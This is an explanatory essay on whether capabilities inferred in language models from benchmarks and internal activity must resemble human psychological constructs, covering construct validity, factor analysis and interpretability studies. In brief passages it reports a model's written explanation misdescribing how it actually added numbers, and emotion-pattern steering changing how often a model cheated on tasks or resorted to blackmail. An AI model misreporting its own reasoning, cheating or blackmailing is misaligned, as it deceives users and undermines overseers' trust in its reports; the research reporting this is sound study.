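# Must constructs found in AI models resemble human ones to predict and explain what the models do?

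## What a construct is and how it could resemble a human one

In psychology, a construct is a property, such as intelligence or anxiety, that nobody can observe directly and that researchers infer from several measurements. Artificial intelligence researchers now do the same with large language models, the programs trained on huge amounts of text that underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They use test scores, questionnaire answers and activity inside the network to infer that a model has reasoning ability, comprehension or even a personality. Nearly all of this vocabulary comes from the study of humans. Researchers disagree about whether a property found in a model must resemble the human property of the same name to predict or explain anything the model does.

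### From scores to a construct

Suppose a model does well on several mathematics benchmarks, and people say that it has mathematical reasoning. A benchmark is a set of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, mentions MATH, FrontierMath, AIME 2024 and MathBench. Scores on these four benchmarks record how the model did on their questions. People who say the model has mathematical reasoning are also claiming that the scores have a common source in the model, and that this source will matter for problems nobody has tried on it yet. They need to know about those other problems because, as Kearns points out, hardly anyone cares about a particular benchmark for its own sake. They want to know whether the model can file their taxes or teach mathematics to their children.

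A score can also misrepresent the ability it is meant to measure. If the questions in MATH were in a model's training data and the model memorised the answers, its score on MATH would rise without any improvement in its mathematical ability. We can describe this problem only if we distinguish the score from the ability.

Psychologists made this separation long ago. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, defined a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". In their example, an imaginary Test X correlates at .50 (where 0 is no relation and 1 is a perfect one) with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough to forecast sweating, but not to show that Test X measures proneness to anxiety, because it might just as well measure academic ambition.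 Cronbach and Meehl then add that Test X correlates at .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is and at .68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims, which makes ambition an unlikely interpretation.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct it is supposed to measure. Cronbach and Meehl thought it mattered most where no single observation could serve as the standard, so the evidence had to come from many relations, which together they called a nomological network. A statistical model represents the construct with a latent variable, a quantity that researchers estimate from the scores, usually by treating each score as a weighted sum of a few such quantities plus error. The latent variable is easy to confuse with the construct. Software can extract latent variables from almost any table of benchmark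 results, but it is still unclear whether one of them represents mathematical reasoning or something less interesting, such as practice with multiple-choice questions.

### Tests that agree, and tests that agree too much

Convergent and discriminant validity are two important checks on whether tests measure the ability they are meant to measure. Convergent validity requires that tests of the same ability agree with each other. If MATH and FrontierMath both measure mathematical reasoning, a model that is above average on one should be above average on the other. Discriminant validity requires that these tests agree more with each other than with tests of something else. If MATH scores correlated as closely with scores on geography quizzes as with FrontierMath scores, Kearns notes, there would be little reason to credit models with a specifically mathematical ability, even though they were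 solving mathematical problems.

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, gave the two checks their classic form. Their best example is an early test of "social intelligence" that failed. Its sense of humour subtest correlated at only .30 and .31 with two other subtests of social intelligence, but at .48 with the comprehension subtest of an ordinary test of mental alertness. The data therefore gave no reason to treat social intelligence as a separate trait. Campbell and Fiske also warned that every score reflects both the trait and the method of measuring it, so scores on two tests may correlate only because the tests share a format.

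Both problems occur in AI. For *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was meant to measure, and compared the benchmarks' rankings of the models. Capability benchmarks with the same label mostly agreed, but reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as with one another. For each pair of benchmarks, the team then hid a fifth of the individual answers and tried to predict them, first from one ability per model and then from a separate ability for each benchmark. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, using separate abilities improved prediction by an average of 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks and 0.011 for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark. Separating reasoning from knowledge therefore helped no more than separating one reasoning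 benchmark from another.

Format also mattered. Across benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal of harmful requests, a shared scoring method predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. These results do not show that reasoning and knowledge are the same thing in a model, because Desai and colleagues did not first remove whatever general ability runs through all the benchmarks, and a strong general ability could hide a real difference.

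### The human map of abilities

People's scores on different tests are also correlated. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman observed that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others that had little to do with it, and he attributed this to a general factor, g. A factor is a latent variable that researchers estimate from how scores on many tests correlate across the people who take them. It is general if nearly every test in the set is clearly related to it, or "loads" on it.

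A general factor does not account for everything, because some groups of tests hang together more closely than g alone would lead one to expect. Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the leading map of human cognitive abilities, therefore has three levels. Narrow abilities, such as continuing a number sequence, are at the bottom and g is at the top. In between come the broad abilities:

- fluid reasoning, which is solving unfamiliar problems
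- comprehension-knowledge, which is what a person has learned and can put to use
- quantitative knowledge
- reading and writing
- short-term memory, and long-term storage and retrieval
- visual processing, auditory processing and processing speed

Psychologists dispute the map even for people. John Horn, one of the three psychologists it is named after, never accepted g. "Mathematical reasoning" also has no single place on the map, because mathematics problems draw on both fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge.

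Each term on the map also gets part of its meaning from its links to the others. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) uses reasoning as the example. Calling a person a good reasoner partly means expecting them to have a good working memory, and expecting nothing in particular about their emotional intelligence. Some studies suggest that language models score very high on reasoning but very low on working memory. If so, either the tests are at fault or "reasoning" is linked to different constructs in a model than in a person.

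### Four kinds of resemblance

A construct in a model can resemble a human one in content, structure, mechanism or role, and none of these guarantees the others.

Resemblance in content means that the same kind of task calls for the ability in models as in people. It is the easiest kind of resemblance to obtain, because researchers only have to give models the tests that people take. The Winograd Schema Challenge, for instance, gives sentences like "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too small" and asks what is too small. People answer from what they know about objects and containers. By 2020, language models were getting more than 90% right. *Toward Best Research Practices in AI Psychology* (Ivanova, 2024) reports that models still chose the expected answer more often than chance when researchers cut the trophy and the suitcase out of the sentence, or removed its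 first half, leaving nothing to reason about. Word associations must therefore have accounted for part of the score, so a high score was much weaker evidence of everyday knowledge in models than in people, even though both did the same tasks.

Structure is how abilities correlate with one another. In 2024 the psychologists Ilić and Gignac took benchmark results for 591 models and tried to group them under four abilities identified in humans: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and domain-specific knowledge. According to Kearns, the four groups did not fit the data, but a simpler structure did, with a general factor on which every benchmark loaded heavily and a second factor that combined reading and writing with domain-specific knowledge. So the general factor in humans had a counterpart in the models, but the broad abilities below it largely did not. Even the general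 factor may resemble the human one only in its pattern of correlations, because Kearns finds that the dominant factor in such data seems to represent model size, which has no equivalent in people.

Researchers have to look inside the network to compare mechanisms. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a report by Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes one similarity to human reasoning and one difference. When asked for the capital of the state where Dallas is, Claude 3.5 Haiku first activated a representation of Texas and then arrived at Austin. When the researchers replaced that representation with one of California, the answer changed to Sacramento. Most people would presumably think of Texas first too. To add 36 and 59, however, the model ran two processes in parallel, one for the rough size of the sum and one for its last digit. Yet its written explanation described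 the method taught in school, including carrying the 1.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, works out which month comes six months after August by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and turning 14 into February. A person might instead count through the months or picture them in a circle. The researchers confirmed this finding by copying internal activity from one question to another. Activity from "6 + 8 =", put into a question about months, tended to produce February, and activity from the August question, put into a sum, tended to produce 14. The content is the same as in the human case, but the process is almost certainly different.

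A construct resembles a human one in role if it has the same relations to behaviour and outcomes. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters who felt one of 171 emotions, and extracted a pattern for each emotion from the network's activity. They then asked the model to choose between pairs of activities, and rated each activity by how often it won, as chess players are rated. Strengthening the "blissful" pattern while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and strengthening the "hostile" pattern lowered it by 303. The patterns also affected how often the model cheated on tasks or resorted to blackmail. The emotions might have roughly these effects in a person. However, Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting emotional state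 in the network's activity, and they stress that their results do not imply the model feels anything.

A construct can also keep its role when its content changes. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) suggests that a counterpart of anxiety in a language model might consist of expressions of uncertainty, negative wording and hesitant answers. It would not include the sweating palms in Cronbach and Meehl's example.

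### Prediction and explanation

How closely we should require a construct to resemble a human one depends on what the construct is for. Prediction means anticipating results on new tasks, and explanation means identifying what makes the difference to the result. The two often go together, but *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes a dispute over analogies in which two explanations support some of the same predictions. Webb and colleagues had reported in 2023 that language models could match or beat the average person at puzzles that require applying a change in one string of letters to another. Lewis and Mitchell gave models the same kind of puzzle with a shuffled alphabet, saw performance fall, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting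 letter positions, which the models did badly without a programming tool. Both sides would predict a poor score on the next shuffled puzzle, but they would disagree about what happens once the models have the tool, which is when the explanation becomes useful.

The month questions illustrate the same point with evidence from inside a network. Llama answered 82% of them correctly when the interval was a year or less, which is a fair basis for predicting how it will do on similar questions but doesn't explain why it fails. Feucht and colleagues also looked at longer intervals, including questions that Llama got wrong, such as twenty months after October. In 63% of their interventions, the network had the correct sum, which is 30 in this example. Where Llama had the correct sum but still answered wrongly, it had failed to convert the sum back to a month.

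The question is whether a construct in a model must resemble a human one in any of the four respects to predict and explain what the model does. Freiesleben would start from human theory, so that words like "reasoning" keep their usual meaning, and revise that theory where models differ. Millière and Rathkopf treat human abilities as a starting point, not a requirement. They count a general method of addition as real competence at addition, however strange the method, and call denying this "mechanistic chauvinism". *From Prompts to Constructs* would preserve a construct's role but let the mechanism differ. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) takes a similar position and warns against the "jingle fallacy", the error of treating two things as one because they share a name. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) defines its constructs, such as suggestibility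 and sycophancy (a tendency to flatter and agree), by the behaviour of artificial systems. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, want researchers to stop using human tests on AI and develop new ones for it.

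## The argument that a construct can be real without a human counterpart

Psychologists did not accept anxiety as a construct because it resembled something in another species. They accepted it because it helped them predict and explain what people do. The argument against requiring human resemblance holds constructs in AI models to the same standard. Its parts are scattered through the literature, but put together it has four steps:

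1. A construct earns its place if differences in it make a difference to performance, if it holds on new tasks, and if changing it changes behaviour.
2. Something in a model could meet all of these conditions even if humans have nothing like it.
3. A construct that has earned its place is real in the sense that matters for prediction and explanation.
4. So a construct in a model can be real in that sense without a human counterpart.

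The conclusion is modest. It leaves open whether any particular construct passes, and whether human psychology is a good place to look for candidates.

Each condition rules out a different mistake. A construct has to make a difference to performance because researchers can sometimes read a quantity off a network's internal activity even though, as Millière and Rathkopf point out, it contributes little to what the network does. It has to hold on new tasks because a factor may summarise one table of benchmark scores well but be useless for the next benchmark. And a construct may predict well only because it is correlated with something else, such as the amount of training data, which changing the construct while holding everything else fixed would reveal. Llama 3.1 8B's method of adding months as numbers does well on this last test, because intervening on the sum tended to change the month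 in the answer, and would have done so even if no human had ever worked out a date that way.

It is hard to deny that a model could meet the conditions without resembling a person, but people disagree about whether meeting them is enough for a construct to be real.

### What theories of measurement require

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argued in *The Concept of Validity* that a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. By this standard, MATH measures mathematical reasoning in language models only if that attribute exists in the models and those with more of it score higher because of it. A correlation between MATH and FrontierMath would not establish this. Borsboom and colleagues wanted validation research to study how an attribute produces the scores, not how it relates to other attributes. The standard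 is demanding, but a cause of benchmark scores could meet it without having a counterpart in people.

Cronbach and Meehl had required less of a construct. Their definition mentions people, presumably because they were writing about psychological tests, but the principles behind it don't depend on that. In their view, scientists make clear what something is by stating the laws in which it occurs. These laws may connect observations with each other, constructs with observations, or constructs with other constructs, and they may hold only with some probability. A construct is admissible if it belongs to a network of such laws, at least some of which involve things one can observe. Adding it is worthwhile if it leads to new relations that observation confirms, or lets scientists predict the same observations with fewer laws. Researchers adopt a construct on these grounds, but they never prove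 it correct.

In one example from physics, the sun and a gas in a laboratory both have a temperature, although nobody measures the two in the same way. Physicists are justified in using one word because a well-supported theory connects both measurements to the same quantity. By the same reasoning, a memory test for people and a memory test for models could measure the same construct without sharing any questions. Two identical tests could also measure different constructs if their scores related differently to everything else.

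Freiesleben prefers this account for language models because it does not require showing that reasoning exists inside them. Interpretability research, which studies what the parts of a network do, has mostly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as facts about Paris, the Golden Gate Bridge, or addition. Freiesleben sees no convincing equivalent yet for an ability as broad as reasoning. A follower of Borsboom could refuse to speak of capabilities in models at all, but Freiesleben finds this too restrictive, since people use such language to describe, predict and evaluate models whatever its metaphysics. The follower could instead say that a capability is the behaviour. That gives up the causal explanation, because a model's behaviour on reasoning tasks may correlate with its behaviour on tasks about other people's beliefs but does not cause it.

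Freiesleben also considers Samuel Messick and Michael Kane's theory that validity depends on whether evidence supports how people interpret and use a score. Their theory, too, avoids claims about whether the construct exists, but it offers little help in saying what the construct is.

Borsboom and colleagues had already objected to relying on networks of relations: "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size." Freiesleben replies that correlations are at least necessary, because anything in the models that causes the scores should produce systematic correlations. Even if nothing in the models plays that role, a good fit between theory and data partly justifies using the theory's vocabulary. This conclusion is weaker than the claim that the construct is real. It may be enough for someone choosing a model for a job, but it is hardly enough for someone who wants to know why the model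 fails. Freiesleben also doubts that such constructs exist because interpretability research has found little so far, so better evidence from inside networks could weaken those doubts.

### Patterns and compression

It is unclear what it takes for something as abstract as an ability to exist. Dennett (1991) faced the same difficulty with beliefs in *Real Patterns*, where he compared them to centres of gravity. Engineers rely on centres of gravity, so it would be odd to call them fictions, even though nobody will find one by taking an object apart. Dennett proposed that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every item, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

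The website Geometry Matters illustrates the idea with six pictures of a checkerboard, each noisier than the last. Uncompressed, every picture takes up 65 kilobytes. Compression shrinks the clean one to 1 kilobyte and the next four to 19, 30, 46 and 58 kilobytes, but it doesn't shrink the noisiest. The pattern fades gradually, and how much of it remains depends on the picture rather than on who is looking at it.

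The same reasoning applies to benchmark scores. Testing 50 models on 40 benchmarks would give 2,000 scores. One number for each model's ability and two for each benchmark (how hard it is, and how sharply scores on it rise with ability) make 130 numbers. If those 130 numbers reproduced the 2,000 scores almost exactly, the scores would contain a real pattern in Dennett's sense, whether or not people's scores contained the same one.

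This standard is easy to meet, though, since practice with multiple-choice questions could compress a table of scores just as well as reasoning ability could. Philosophers also disagree about how real Dennett's patterns are. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) finds this unclear and proposes a stricter criterion, based on how difficult it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having the pattern. A short program can do this if the pattern is really there, whereas needing an enormous one would suggest that the pattern is in the program rather than the system. Even if a pattern in the scores meets this criterion, we can't be sure from it what would happen if somebody changed whatever produces it.

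### What it takes to have a capability

A table of scores shows how models differ, but Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, ask what it means to say that a single model can do something. Their short answer is that a model can do X if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". They don't mean that the model has intentions. An output counts as an attempt at addition if the best explanation of it is that it was directed at adding.

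They reach this answer by imagining a man called Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. One correct judgement could be luck, so we would want to see him succeed reliably. Failing in a badly lit room would not show that he lacked the ability. Even a perfect record would prove little if he had memorised these particular vases, or if he was sorting them by condition and the forgeries happened to be the shabby ones.

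Language models' test scores can understate or overstate their abilities. Lakretz and colleagues found that people beat language models at keeping track of grammatical agreement in deeply nested sentences. But Millière and Rathkopf note that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. When Lampinen put a few examples into the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better, so the original test conditions had hidden their ability. BERT, an early language model, scored well on tests of whether one statement follows from others, largely by using shortcuts such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. GPT-4 had memorised most of a well-known set of questions about cause and effect.

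Harding and Sharadin suggest telling such cases apart by changing the question, sometimes in ways that should affect the answer and sometimes in ways that shouldn't. Suppose a model answers 57 when someone asks for 23 + 34. If it is adding, its answer should change to 58 when 23 becomes 24, but stay the same when the question is reworded as "what is the sum of 23 and 34?" If the prompt begins with an instruction to output 57 whatever the question is, the model's original answer is still correct, but it would presumably still be 57 after 23 became 24. In that case, "repeating the number in the instruction" explains the answer better than "adding" does.

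A full evaluation would put many questions to the model under several sets of conditions, such as different styles of prompt. The researchers would discard the answers that were not attempts at the task and check whether the model reliably succeeded on the rest under at least one set of conditions. Failed attempts would still count against the model. Harding and Sharadin warn against claims about a model's ability when it "tries" on only a very narrow range of questions.

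The account does not require the model to succeed in the way a person would. A model that added by a method nobody had ever used would pass the behavioural test. But the test cannot separate two capabilities that lead to the same behaviour in all conditions. Harding and Sharadin give the example of "genuine" understanding of language and mere sensitivity to which words occur together. To make progress on such cases, researchers may have to intervene on the model's internal workings, which would again rely on the condition that changing a construct should change behaviour.

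### The human case as a starting point

Millière and Rathkopf think one reason people demand a human counterpart is mechanistic chauvinism, the tendency to assume that a model's method lacks generality whenever it differs substantially from the human one, even if the model performs at least as well as people. Their slogan for it is "all cognitive kinds are *human* cognitive kinds", where a kind is roughly a category about which science can generalise.

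A model can be competent at addition without adding the way people do, as long as its procedure is general. A model that relied on a giant table of memorised sums would not be competent, because it could not add numbers whose sum was missing from the table. An unfamiliar method can still be a bad one, as BERT's shortcuts were. But researchers found that out by constructing examples on which the shortcuts gave wrong answers, and they could not have inferred it merely from the fact that people reason differently.

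Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, accept that defining cognition as exclusively human is logically valid but consider it unproductive. Science often advances by extending a concept beyond its first use. For example, researchers long treated emotion and self-awareness as uniquely human but have since found it useful to ascribe them to animals. Millière and Rathkopf similarly argue that if having a competence meant, by definition, having a brain that implements it, no program running on silicon could have it, and no experiment would be relevant to the question.

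Humans are the only undisputed example of cognition that works through language, and language models learned from text that humans wrote, so it would be strange to ignore human abilities when studying models. Millière and Rathkopf agree, and they treat human abilities as what the philosopher Ali Boyle calls "investigative kinds". A human ability gives researchers a rough idea of what to look for, but a model can have a cognitive ability without matching the human version.

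Boyle (2024), in *Disagreement & classification in comparative cognitive science*, discusses nonhuman minds in general. Two scientists with the same evidence may disagree about whether an animal has some human capacity. Boyle suggests treating this as a question about natural kinds, asking whether the animal's capacity belongs to the same kind as ours. If it does not, the animal may still have a capacity of another kind. This fits well with the view Khalidi (2023) defends in *Cognitive Kinds*, that cognitive kinds are nodes in causal networks. There seems to be no reason why every such node should occur in humans.

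In practice, researchers start from a human ability, design tasks to test it, study how the model does them, and revise their idea of the ability. They then use the revised idea to design new tasks. Millière and Rathkopf expect that this process could produce a new set of cognitive kinds that fit the strengths and weaknesses of machines better than human ones do.

Cronbach and Meehl, writing about psychological tests, describe a precedent. The concept of temperature began with the fact that some things feel hotter than others. The expansion of mercury agreed with what people felt, and then gave more regular results than touch did, such as nearly constant melting points for samples of the same material. Eventually the kinetic theory explained why heat makes mercury expand. By then the human sense of heat, the original standard, was of minor importance. No one knows whether the concept of "reasoning"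 in models will develop the same way. Thermometers replaced touch as the standard because they revealed regularities that touch had missed, and a construct made for models would have to be justified in a similar way.

### Does "reasoning" still mean reasoning?

The network account raises an awkward objection, even though it seemed to be the most accommodating theory of measurement. If a construct gets its meaning from its relations, then changing the relations changes the meaning. Cronbach and Meehl accept that altering the network to fit new observations in effect redefines the construct. Freiesleben applies this to models and concludes that researchers who use different networks for reasoning have different conceptions of reasoning. So if "reasoning" in a model had no connection with working memory, we might only have changed what we mean by "reasoning", rather than discovered that models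 reason in a peculiar way.

Using one word for two constructs can cause confusion. Cronbach and Meehl imagine one psychologist who uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another who includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces the second psychologist that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it does not. The risk of confusion is greater for people who read that a model is good at reasoning, because they may not know that "reasoning" has more than one definition. They are likely to expect of the model what they would expect of a colleague who reasons well, including broad knowledge and a good memory.

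This is a reason to use the word "reasoning" carefully, but not to doubt the construct. If a factor in models' scores predicts how they will do on new tasks, it will do so whatever it is called. Researchers could rename it, or keep "reasoning" and state which of the relations found in humans still hold. Freiesleben would stay close to the human meaning, whereas Sühr, Dorner and colleagues regard even giving human tests to AI as an ontological error. In an earlier talk, *Don't Ask* (2020), Boyle argued that researchers' theoretical interests help to determine where one capacity ends and another begins. What looks like a dispute about words may therefore be a disagreement about what the classification is for. Someone who studies models to learn about human reasoning has good reason to insist on the relations found in humans, while someone who only wants to know which model will do their taxes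 correctly has no such reason.

However, if a construct in models need not have the same relations to other constructs that it has in people, researchers cannot simply rely on the evidence psychologists have collected for those relations. For example, the link between reasoning and working memory in people cannot support a prediction about a model until someone has checked for the same link in models. If the link is missing, Freiesleben thinks researchers should often suspect the benchmarks first, because benchmark designers are only gradually developing rigorous ways to validate them.

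### When a name explains nothing

Suppose someone says a model solves logic puzzles because it has high reasoning ability, but their only evidence of that ability is that it solves logic puzzles. This explanation is circular. Extracting a factor from the scores does not help much, because the factor only summarizes the scores.

Cronbach and Meehl wrote that someone who merely lists the tests that load on a factor is not using a construct. Saying what the tests have in common introduces a construct, because it implies something about tests that nobody has tried. They give the example of an invented intelligence test with seven parts. Vocabulary, arithmetic, general information and similarities correlate with each other, but reaction time, dividing a line in half and telling apart two points of touch on the skin do not. The researcher concludes that the common factor is skill at manipulating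 words. Further evidence supports this, because people with low scores have trouble expressing their ideas and misread complex directions. But then a block-arranging test with instructions in pantomime loads strongly on the same factor, and the researcher has to revise that conclusion. "Manipulation of words" was more than a label for four scores because a new test could show it was wrong.

Explanation requires more than description and prediction. Harding and Sharadin follow the philosopher James Woodward in holding that a good explanation should let us work out what would have happened if things had been different. "Adding" explains the answer 57 because it also lets us work out what the answer to 24 + 34 would have been. "High reasoning ability" could explain a model's scores in a similar way if researchers could raise or lower the ability and performance then rose or fell on the tasks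 that need it, but didn't change on the others. Factors derived from the scores of many individuals face another difficulty. Borsboom and colleagues argue in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* that what accounts for differences between people need not be a process within any one of them.

The objection therefore succeeds against any construct supported only by a pattern of scores. At present, that probably includes most of the broad abilities that people infer from benchmark results. These abilities may be useful for prediction, but they have not yet met the condition that changing them changes behaviour.

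### Prediction without explanation: the case of Centaur

A system can also predict behavior extremely well without helping us understand why it happens. Critics say this of Centaur, a language model that Binz and colleagues built to predict human choices. They trained Llama 3.1 70B further on Psych-101, a collection of more than ten million decisions that people made in 160 psychological experiments. Centaur became good at predicting participants' choices, and Binz and colleagues offered it as a candidate for a unified theory of cognition. They also reported that its internal activity became more closely aligned with human brain activity.

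Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, regard this as an "ascription fallacy": inferring that a machine works like a person because it behaves like one, and then explaining its behaviour with theories about people. They point out that an aeroplane flies, but not by the same means as a bird. Binz and colleagues trained Centaur to match human choices, so we should expect a close match whatever goes on inside the model. The alignment with brain activity could arise merely because the people and the model were dealing with the same task.

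The critics applied LAPITHS, their framework for judging such claims, to an experiment called the two-step task. In one version, the participant picks one of two rockets, each of which flies to its usual planet 70% of the time and to the other planet otherwise. On arrival, the participant picks one of two aliens, who may or may not have treasure. The chances of treasure change gradually during the game. People seem to combine repeating choices that led to treasure with planning based on where each rocket usually goes.

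From theories of how people do this, Da Pelo and colleagues derived four requirements: learning from each outcome as it arrives, planning with the known routes, holding information in memory, and having a memory of limited size. In their judgement Centaur met only the requirement of holding information in memory. They gave it 0.17 out of 1 for structure, 0.37 for the range of its abilities and 0.96 for its match with human performance. Structure counted for half of the total and the other two for a quarter each:

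0.5 × 0.17 + 0.25 × 0.37 + 0.25 × 0.96 ≈ 0.42

Changing the weights by 30% in either direction kept the total between 0.32 and 0.51. But the result depends heavily on the scoring criteria, which give a mechanism no credit for structure unless it appears in a theory of human learning. That is reasonable if the aim is to find out whether Centaur explains people. Using the same scale to decide whether Centaur has real abilities of its own would be a clear case of mechanistic chauvinism.

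Da Pelo and colleagues also wanted to show that models without Centaur's special training could predict people's choices about as well as Centaur. They connected five other language models to a retrieval system that supplied information about the rewards in the task. They compared the models by average negative log-likelihood, the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability a model gave to the choice a person made. Lower scores are better, and guessing at random between two options scores log 2, or about 0.693.

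| System | Average negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.51 |
| Five language models with retrieval | 0.54 to 0.58 |
| Standard cognitive model of the task | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 without the extra training | 0.63 |
| Guessing | 0.693 |

In more familiar terms, Centaur gave the actual choice a geometric average probability of about 60%, and the five rivals gave it between 56% and 58%. The gap is small, but it would be wrong to say that ordinary models matched Centaur on equal terms. Centaur's figure comes straight from its output probabilities, while the critics had to estimate the others by asking the models for each decision 150 times. A more serious problem is that the retrieval system included information about the reward on the current trial. When the critics removed it, the negative log-likelihoods for Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.1 rose to 0.669 and 0.688, hardly better than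 guessing.

The critics' main point would hold even if no rival model came close to Centaur. Many different internal processes could produce the same predictions, so we cannot tell from the predictions alone which one is at work. What further evidence we need depends on whose choices we want to explain. A mechanism in Centaur has to correspond to one in people if it is to explain people's choices, but not if it is to explain Centaur's own. Suppose researchers found a quantity inside Centaur that kept track of every past reward without forgetting any, which no human memory does, and that altering this quantity changed which rocket Centaur picked. They would have explained something about Centaur, even though people play the game differently.

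## Extracting capabilities from the scores of many models

Psychologists inferred g and the broad abilities below it from correlations between people's test scores. Researchers can do the same with AI models by treating each model as a test-taker. The method, factor analysis, does not require factors to resemble human abilities, so it could reveal constructs nobody had thought of. But the factors also depend on choices that researchers cannot make from the scores alone.

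### From a table of scores to factors

Researchers start with a table of scores that has a row for each AI model and a column for each test, and calculate the correlation between every pair of columns.

Factor analysis accounts for these correlations with an equation for each AI model, given here in the notation Kearns uses:

*x* = *Lf* + *e*

- *x* is the list of the AI model's scores on *p* tests, here in standard deviations above or below the average.
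- *f* is the list of its levels on *k* factors, where *k* is smaller than *p*.
- *L* is a table of loadings with *p* rows and *k* columns. It is the same for every AI model.
- *e* is a list of *p* errors, one for each test. They contain whatever the factors leave unexplained, such as bad luck or trouble with one test's answer format.

The factors have to account for all the correlations between tests. If two AI models have the same level on every factor, knowing which one does better at algebra should not help us predict which will do better at geometry.

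Suppose four tests measure two factors, mathematics and comprehension, which correlate at 0.5. Algebra loads 0.9 and geometry 0.8 on mathematics, while reading loads 0.8 and summarising 0.7 on comprehension. All other loadings are zero. An AI model one standard deviation above average in mathematics and half a standard deviation below in comprehension should score 0.9 in algebra, 0.8 in geometry, −0.4 in reading and −0.35 in summarising. If it scores 0.6 in algebra, the error is −0.3.

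The correlation between two tests of the same factor is the product of their loadings, so algebra and geometry correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. For tests of different factors, we also multiply by the correlation between the factors.

| | Geometry | Reading | Summarising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.315 |
| Geometry | | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Reading | | | 0.56 |

In practice, researchers have only the scores. They have to work backwards from the correlations between scores to the loadings, and then estimate each AI model's level on each factor.

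### Choosing, rotating and naming factors

Researchers must first decide how many factors to look for. Adding a factor never makes the fit worse, so a good fit alone doesn't justify adding one. A common method, parallel analysis, compares the real table with random tables of the same size and keeps only the factors that account for more variance than chance would produce. Kearns applied it to the scores of 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark of difficult puzzles and language problems, and five factors met this criterion.

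Researchers must also choose a rotation. In the example, we can replace mathematics and comprehension with two uncorrelated factors representing the sum of the two abilities and the difference between them. This changes the loadings but leaves the correlations between the tests the same, apart from rounding.

| Test | Mathematics | Comprehension | General ability | Mathematics rather than language |
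|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 0.9 | 0 | 0.78 | 0.45 |
| Geometry | 0.8 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Reading | 0 | 0.8 | 0.69 | −0.40 |
| Summarising | 0 | 0.7 | 0.61 | −0.35 |

We therefore cannot tell from the scores whether these models have two related abilities or one general ability plus a leaning towards mathematics or language. Researchers usually prefer a rotation in which each test loads strongly on few factors. This preference is sensible because such a rotation is easier to interpret, but it isn't evidence about the models.

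Finally, someone has to name the factors, because the software outputs only loadings. They look at the tests with high loadings on each factor and judge what those tests have in common.

### Testing a structure in advance

The factor analysis described so far is exploratory, meaning that the software estimates every loading. In confirmatory factor analysis, researchers fix some loadings at zero beforehand, based on a theory of what each test measures. Ilić and Gignac used this method when they tried to fit a theory of human abilities to language models' scores.

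The restriction makes the theory testable. In the example, two factors and four tests give eight loadings to estimate, or effectively seven because the factors can be rotated. There are only six correlations, so infinitely many solutions would fit them. Setting four loadings to zero leaves five numbers to estimate, the other four loadings and the correlation between the factors, and these must reproduce all six correlations. They can do so only if the algebra–reading correlation times the geometry–summarising one equals the algebra–summarising correlation times the geometry–reading one. In the table, both products are 0.1008. If the products in real data differed by more than chance could explain, the theory would be wrong.

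### Principal components

Many analyses of benchmarks use principal component analysis instead. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the test scores that captures as much of the variance as possible, and each later component does the same with the variance that remains. Kearns points out that this amounts to a factor model without the error term. If a benchmark has a confusing answer format that lowers some models' scores, that effect therefore ends up in the components.

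In the example, the largest component has positive weights on all four tests and accounts for 57% of the variance. The next contrasts mathematics with language and accounts for another 25%. Together they account for about four fifths of the variance, but the two abilities that generated the scores produced less than two thirds of it, so the components also include some of the error.

Borsboom (2006) objects to treating components as causes. A component is calculated from the scores, much as a total is, so it cannot have caused them. Borsboom and colleagues make a similar point about socioeconomic status, which researchers may calculate from income, education and neighbourhood. Someone's socioeconomic status improves because they get a pay rise, not the other way round.

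### Three factors in 29 language models

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) reported what they believed was the first study of this kind on language models. They used the results of 29 models on 27 of the 34 tasks in HELM, a large collection of benchmarks. They dropped the other tasks because they had too many missing results or no clear cognitive basis. The models had between 0.41 billion and 530 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network.

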